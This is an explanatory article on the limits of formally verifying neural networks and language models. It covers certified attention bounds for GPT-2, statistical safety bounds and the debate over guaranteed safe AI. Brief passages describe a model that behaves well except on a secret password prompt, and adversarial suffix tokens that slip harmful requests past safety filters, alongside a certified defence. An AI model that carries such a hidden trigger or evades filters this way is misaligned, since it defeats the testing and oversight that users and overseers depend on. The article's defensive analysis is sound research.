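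Methods for training provably robust networks can keep $\rho$ small, but those networks lose accuracy. CROWN's linear bounds loosen more slowly. Anyone verifying a frontier-size model would therefore have to choose between a pass that takes little compute but is almost certainly too loose and a much tighter one that could take as much compute as training the model. Even the tighter pass might not prove the property, since α,β-CROWN's full set of methods leaves 77 of the 200 ViT properties unsettled on networks with at most three transformer layers.

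### What case splits add

Splitting a problem into cases uses memory as well as time, because α,β-CROWN stores a set of adjustable slopes for each case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that these slopes, not the weights, take up most of the memory:

| Network | Weights | Peak memory | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, 6 layers | 1.5 MB | 1,537 MB | 49,888 subproblems, up to 4,096 at once |
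| ViT, 2 transformer layers | 0.3 MB | 1,020 MB | 78 subproblems |
| CIFAR-100, larger network | 95 MB | 4,611 MB | proved without splitting |

On the digit classifier, raising the number of simultaneous subproblems from 512 to 4,096 increased memory use by 1,326 megabytes. That is about 0.37 megabytes per subproblem, or 250 bytes per neuron. At the same rate, the $10^{10}$ neurons in the frontier example would need 2.5 terabytes per subproblem. The true figure could be higher, because in deeper networks the verifier can use separate slopes for each layer whose limits it computes.

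If the verifier computes the limits on hidden neurons once and then needs only one new output bound per subproblem, at 20 seconds each, the 1.1 billion subproblems of the quadrotor proof would take one GPU about 700 years at frontier size, plus the time for the initial pass.

There is no reason to expect so few subproblems for a frontier model. Even if only one neuron in a million were unstable, the example would have 10,000 unstable neurons, and each can double the number of cases.

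## Which properties of language models can be proved

For ACAS Xu, engineers could state a property as simple conditions on numbers. A language model takes a sequence of tokens and produces another, usually by randomly sampling one token at a time. The properties people care about most, such as harmlessness and honesty, are the hardest to state because nobody has a formula that separates harmless or honest answers from the rest.

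### What can be written down

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) separates claims about the world from claims about a calculation. Proving "This legal brief is sound" would require a formal description of the law and the facts. A program can prove "Given this table of claims and sources, the sources cover 82.3% of the claims by weight" with arithmetic alone, but the table may be wrong if another AI model filled it in.

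Researchers commonly use a judge in place of a definition of harm. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) call an answer harmful if an "oracle" labels it so. The oracle can be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Any guarantee is therefore about the oracle's labels, including the wrong ones. They also assume that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, nothing that follows can make it harmless. This is reasonable for instructions for making a weapon, but not for an answer that states a dangerous myth in order to refute it.

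Honesty is even harder to prove, because it depends on whether a model's answer matches what the model represents as true, and researchers have no agreed way to read those representations from the weights.

Some properties compare several runs of the same model, so checking them doesn't require judging what the text means. *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) treats fairness this way, requiring consistent outputs when gender-related words change. Like local robustness, this property is weaker than one about meaning, but it can be stated exactly.

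### Counting the prompts

If a vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, there are $|V|^n$ prompts of length $n$. GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that is still popular for experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257. Suppose a computer could check a million prompts per second:

| Prompt length in tokens | Number of prompts | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 billion | 42 minutes |
| 3 | $1.3 \times 10^{14}$ | 4 years |
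| 4 | $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 200,000 years |
| 10 | $1.0 \times 10^{47}$ | $3 \times 10^{33}$ years |

As Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, a tester who can only run the model can't reduce this count in the worst case by choosing prompts cleverly. The model might behave well on every prompt except the one that contains a secret password, and the tester might try that prompt last.

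A verifier that uses the model's weights can determine whether a property holds for a whole set of inputs at once. But researchers have to define the set, and text has no natural equivalent of "every pixel may change by up to 1/255". They therefore usually work with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens or sentences inside a model, because they can specify a range for each number.

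The safeNLP benchmark uses whole sentences, in tasks such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into an embedding, which a small classifier then labels. The verifier analyses only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters.

Its results therefore don't translate directly into statements about text. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and there may be no sentence that the language model would turn into that list. A proof covers a paraphrase only if the language model maps that paraphrase to a point inside the box.

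### Proofs about attention in GPT-2

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed language models when every number in the embeddings of a short text can change by up to $\varepsilon$. They tried to prove that the predicted label or next token stays the same for whole models, and that the token with the most weight stays the same for individual attention heads, which assign weights to earlier tokens. They represented the possible values as zonotopes extended with products and constraints, which keep the multiplication of queries by keys exact.

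The table compares the share of cases they certified with the share in which an attack also failed to find a change:

| Model and property | $\varepsilon$ | Certified | Attack failed | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 5 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, attention in second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 45 minutes |
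| BERT-tiny, sentiment of a sentence | 0.002 | 95% | 98% | 0.7 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.001 | 92% | 96% | 22 seconds |
| GPT-2 small, next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | 22 seconds |

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, so a proof about its next token would be a large step. However, only the first row contains proofs. For deeper layers, Zhang and colleagues replace the preceding layers with a linear approximation at the original input and add a margin for its error. They estimate the error from at most a few dozen random points and multiply it by a safety factor, but the worst point may lie between the samples. SobolBox has the same weakness.

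With a safety factor of 1.5, the method wrongly certified two GPT-2 predictions that an attack then changed. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2 and found no further failures in 450 checks, but a factor chosen to pass those checks doesn't make the method sound. They also derived an error limit that needs no sampling. On a small four-layer model, this limit was between 75 and about 2,000 times as large as the sampled estimate, and it grows with every layer.

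The input sets are also tiny. By the researchers' calibration, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Each set therefore contains only one real text, the original, and the results don't cover any change a user could type.

For BERT-tiny, a model with 4.4 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues also tried a set that encloses five paraphrases of a sentence and spreads up to 3,500 times as far. Across three groups of paraphrases, they certified between 43% and 57% of the attention patterns for one first-layer head and between 0% and 57% for the other. These sets contain several real sentences, but the results cover only two attention heads and don't guarantee that the model's answer stays the same.

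Certificates of this kind can help test claims about what parts of a model do. Earlier researchers had identified two heads in GPT-2's first layer that appear to detect repeated names. On 60 prompts with a repeated name, one head attended to the expected token every time, and Zhang and colleagues proved for all 60 that changes of 0.0005 would not alter this. The other head attended to the expected token on 36 prompts, and they could prove stability on only one.

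### Why attention bounds are loose

A verifier can fail to prove a property either because the property is false or because the verifier's bounds are loose, so it helps to know how loose they are. Ataei (2026) studied this for single attention heads in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*. The property is an upper limit on how far a head's output can move in a chosen direction when the vectors it reads vary within small balls.

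When the query is fixed, the exact worst case for a GPT-2 attention head takes a median of 0.13 seconds to compute, so the softmax function is not the main obstacle. The problem is NP-hard, even with two tokens, if both the query and the keys can vary within boxes. An exact solution is still practical when each token instead has a list of permitted substitutes. Such lists can describe real word swaps in the first layer, because each vector there depends on only one token.

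*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest bound on a weighted average of softmax outputs that is possible from separate limits on each score. On small attention networks that tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, the bound raised the share of certified images from 20.3% to 77.8%. With all ten digits and a smaller allowed change, the share rose only from 3.3% to 12.9%. Tightening the bound further requires information that separate limits discard, such as the fact that all the scores in a row depend on the same query.

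A simple sum shows why bounding one operation at a time loses so much. Suppose 768 numbers, the width of GPT-2 small, may vary as long as their squares add up to at most $\rho^2$. The sum of the squares is then at most $\rho^2$. But any single number could reach $\rho$, so a method that bounds each square separately and adds the results gets

$$\underbrace{\rho^2 + \rho^2 + \dots + \rho^2}_{768} = 768\,\rho^2$$

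A very similar loss occurs in the step that rescales values in each layer, where Ataei calculates a factor of 767. Optimising the slopes of the linear bounds can't remove this loss.

Ataei's own method bounds the products together, and its error falls with the square of the allowed change. On every head of GPT-2 small, it gave tighter limits than CROWN and α-CROWN, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. But it is slow. With a varying query, a certificate took a median of 22 seconds for 5 tokens, 115 for 9 and 382 for 13. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and can read 1,024 tokens, so these proofs cover only small components in very short texts.

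The method at least handles rounding carefully. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, the optimisation solver made errors in 230 of 60,154 cases, returning an upper limit below a value the head could reach. Ataei therefore recomputes each limit from the solver's multipliers in a way that is valid even if the multipliers are slightly wrong.

### Checking the networks that explain a model

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verify a different kind of claim. To interpret a language model, researchers often train a second network to imitate part of it using a short list of active "features", each with a label such as "mold growth". A safety auditor who reads the labels is relying on the imitation being accurate. The property is therefore a limit $\delta$ on the difference between a layer $f$ and its imitation $g$:

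$$\forall h \in H:\; \|f(h) - g(h)\|_\infty \le \delta$$

Here $H$ is a box around the layer's values for a sentence and its paraphrases. An attack gives a lower limit on the true worst difference, and the verifier CORA gives an upper limit. Checking one layer for one sentence took a median of 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Most results are for GPT-2, but Ladner and Althoff also verified imitations of layers in models with one to three billion parameters.

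For GPT-2, they proved that $\delta$ is typically below 1 in an early layer, about the size of the differences that paraphrasing causes in the model. $\delta$ is larger in later layers, and attacks find large differences there too, so loose bounds don't fully explain the increase. Training the imitation with verification in mind cut the proven bound by about 90% in one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the top 20 for every input in the box.

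Each of these proofs covers one layer. Ladner and Althoff hope to connect them by showing that inputs in one layer's box always produce outputs inside the next layer's box, but for GPT-2's layer 6 the boxes are still about five times too small.

In their tests, replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next token in 21% of cases. The model is not robust to synonyms in those cases, so even a perfect verifier could not prove that it is. It is also unclear whether the model should be robust to them, since a different word can properly lead to a different continuation.

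### Turning a transformer into an automaton

Instead of bounding a transformer's values, one could replace the transformer with something easier to analyse. A weighted automaton has a fixed list of states and a matrix $M$ for each token, and it computes the value of a text $w_1 \dots w_n$ by multiplication:

$$f(w_1 \dots w_n) = \nu\, M_{w_1} M_{w_2} \cdots M_{w_n}\, \tau$$

where $\nu$ and $\tau$ are fixed vectors for the start and the end. Computer scientists have decades-old algorithms for comparing such automata and checking their properties.

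Agarwal and colleagues describe how to build an automaton from a transformer with a single attention layer. They fill a table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to $\theta$ tokens long, then extract the automaton from the table. If the table has a simple enough structure, the automaton matches the model exactly on texts of up to $\theta$ tokens. Otherwise the error depends on how much of the table the automaton fails to reproduce.

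The work is theoretical and has no experiments, because the method requires too much computation. For GPT-2's vocabulary and $\theta = 2$, the table would have 2.5 billion rows and as many columns. Filling it would require running the model on every text of up to four tokens, which is the exhaustive check that the automaton was supposed to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the computation is exponential and suggest sampling the table instead, but they have not shown how much of the guarantee would still hold.

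### Guarantees that allow exceptions

Statistical methods need only a model's outputs, so they scale to any model that people can run. In conformal prediction, for example, an engineer draws 999 inputs at random from the allowed set and records the largest error. The chance that another input drawn the same way gives a larger error is at most 1 in 1,000. NNV and n2v, which Ladner and colleagues list as entries from Vanderbilt University, use bounds of this kind on some VNN-COMP networks. Unlike an "unsat" verdict, such a bound allows exceptions, and an attacker will search for them rather than draw inputs at random.

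For language models, Nazeri and colleagues consider the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. If $n$ sampled answers are all harmless, the standard upper limit with 99% confidence is

$$1 - 0.005^{1/n}$$

A thousand harmless answers therefore show only that the probability of a harmful one is below 0.53%. Lowering this limit to one in a million takes about 5.3 million answers, all harmless, and the sampling must be repeated for each prompt.

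A search for harmful answers can prove a lower limit on how often a language model gives them. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so the probability that an answer begins in a given way is the product of the probabilities of those tokens. If the tokens of one harmful beginning have probabilities 0.02, 0.1 and 0.5, at least 0.1% of answers are harmful. Another harmful beginning with probabilities 0.02, 0.1 and 0.2 raises the limit to 0.14%. The search can use any heuristic, because missing some harmful beginnings makes the limit lower but still correct.

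Adding up the probabilities of harmful answers can prove that a model is dangerous, but not that it is safe. Doing the same for harmless answers would give a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of a harmful one, but there are so many harmless answers that a search could cover only a tiny part of their total probability.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for image classifiers in 2019, gives a guarantee against an attacker. It adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common classification. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the winning class has probability $p > 0.5$, no change shorter than

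$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, $R$ is 0.58. The guarantee applies to the noisy procedure and not to the original network. It also holds only with high confidence, because $p$ comes from samples, and each answer needs many runs. More noise allows a larger $R$ but usually makes the classifier less accurate.

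Kumar and colleagues gave a simpler guarantee for text in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2024). Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding odd tokens at the end. The defence runs the filter on the full prompt and again after removing the last token, the last two, and so on up to $d$, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If the filter catches the original request, the defence must also catch it with up to $d$ tokens added at the end, because one of the shortened versions is the original request.

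That is a complete proof about real text, and it applies to a filter of any size without requiring any analysis of its weights. But it covers only requests that the filter already recognises as harmful, and the extra checks create more chances to reject harmless prompts. If the added tokens can appear anywhere in the prompt, the number of versions to check grows very quickly.

### Short proofs from understanding a network

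Gross and colleagues (2024) asked in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* whether understanding how a network works makes proofs about it shorter. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest number in a short list and proved lower bounds on their accuracy. With 64 possible numbers and four positions, there are $64^4$ (about 17 million) possible lists, so a computer can also check every list and compare the actual accuracy with the proved bound.

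The shorter proofs rely on an explanation of the network. For example, if the attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and the rest of the network copies whatever the head selects, a proof can treat these steps separately instead of running the network on every list. The proof must also bound the effect of everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the network, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

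The main obstacle was "structureless noise". Each part of the network deviates slightly from the explanation, and a short proof has to assume that all the deviations reach their worst values together. Ataei describes the same loss of tightness for attention bounds. The property is weaker than those in VNN-COMP, because a lower bound on average accuracy tolerates some wrong answers. It can be defined exactly only because the task, finding the largest number in a list, has an undisputed correct answer.

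### Verifying what the model writes

A verifier can check a program written by a language model without analyzing the model itself. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that a powerful AI system write software together with a proof that the software meets a formal specification. A small, trusted checker would then decide whether the software may run. An untrustworthy model might fail to produce a valid proof, but a correct checker would reject an invalid one. They also hoped that AI could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which is much easier to verify.

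*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models could generate code with a proof from a formal specification, a task called vericoding. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages, and language models available at the time solved 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean. Dafny automates much of the proof, while in Lean the model has to write more of it. Success on an older set of Dafny problems had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year, so these rates are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

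The specification remains the weak point. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is valid. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Programmers know this about sorting, but with a hospital's scheduling system, nobody may notice that a condition is missing until the program violates it.

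This approach also covers only outputs that have a formal meaning. A checker can examine a program, a circuit or a proof, but not advice to a patient, because the advice has no specification to meet. It can examine a plan for a robot or a power grid, but only against a mathematical model of the robot or the grid.

### What AI mathematicians change

In 2026 AI systems solved major open problems in mathematics and wrote the proofs in Lean, so that a computer could check every step. Difficult proofs have clearly become easier to find. This helps with verified code and can help with verification tools. Ladner and Althoff used AI to formalise the mathematical steps they added to their verifier, and Lean checked them. This makes an error in that reasoning much less likely, although Lean did not check the verifier's results for each network.

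Proving something about a trained network is unlike proving a famous conjecture, which is short, precise and usually believed for good reasons. A statement about a language model includes billions of weights learned in training, and it may be false, as in the synonym example.

A true property may have no short proof. Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, so proving that none exists is as hard as the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers can be checked quickly. Unless NP equals coNP, which most computer scientists doubt, no proof system has polynomial-length proofs of all true properties, and a better mathematician, human or artificial, couldn't change that.

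This is again a worst-case result, so some networks may well have enough structure for short proofs. AI could help find that structure, which would extend the approach of Gross and colleagues beyond toy tasks. It could also write better verifiers, as Vibecheck's developers have shown, or design networks that are easier to verify. People would still have to decide what "harmless" should mean.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

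The most ambitious case for formal methods is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and 15 co-authors, among them Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They propose that a safe system needs a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the chance of a disaster.

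In a power grid, for instance, the world model would describe the lines and the demand, and the specification would forbid overloads. The verifier could check each action an AI controller proposes before the action takes effect. It would not have to analyse the controller's network, so the network's size would not be an obstacle.

Andrew Dickson replied in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the world model is accurate. For the threats that worry people most, such as an engineered pathogen, an accurate model would have to include human biology and behaviour in more detail than anyone can measure. Better theorem provers don't help, because the missing part is data about the world. A proof delivered with a machine also doesn't show that the machine matches its description, so somebody still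 has to inspect the machine.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that any guarantee is relative to the world model. They answer that the model can be deliberately cautious and include more possibilities than reality does, just as engineers design a bridge for loads it will probably never carry. Goldhaber and Omohundro, in *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* (2024), suggested starting with small, well-understood objects, such as tamper-resistant hardware.

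The disagreement is therefore about whether a world model can be conservative enough to trust and still allow the system to be useful. This is probably possible for a power grid, because physics limits what the lines can do. But a conservative model for a chatbot that answers chemistry questions would have to include readers who use the answers in the worst possible way, and almost no answer would pass verification.

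Even for physical systems, it matters whether a model's assumptions are more or less favourable than reality. Bak and Tran found unsafe flight paths for ACAS Xu in a simplified model with conditions more favourable than real ones, which made the finding worrying. A proof of safety in the same model would have been much weaker evidence about the real system.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded the most direct attempt to build such systems, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI that Dalrymple directed. It set out to develop tools for writing world models and specifications and to try them in areas such as electricity networks. Dickson's objection is weakest for bounded engineering problems like these. The results on language models from 2025 and 2026 give little reason to expect this approach to work for a general-purpose chatbot. Its developers would need a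 world model that includes its users, and the strongest sound proofs about GPT-2 so far cover single layers and attention heads.
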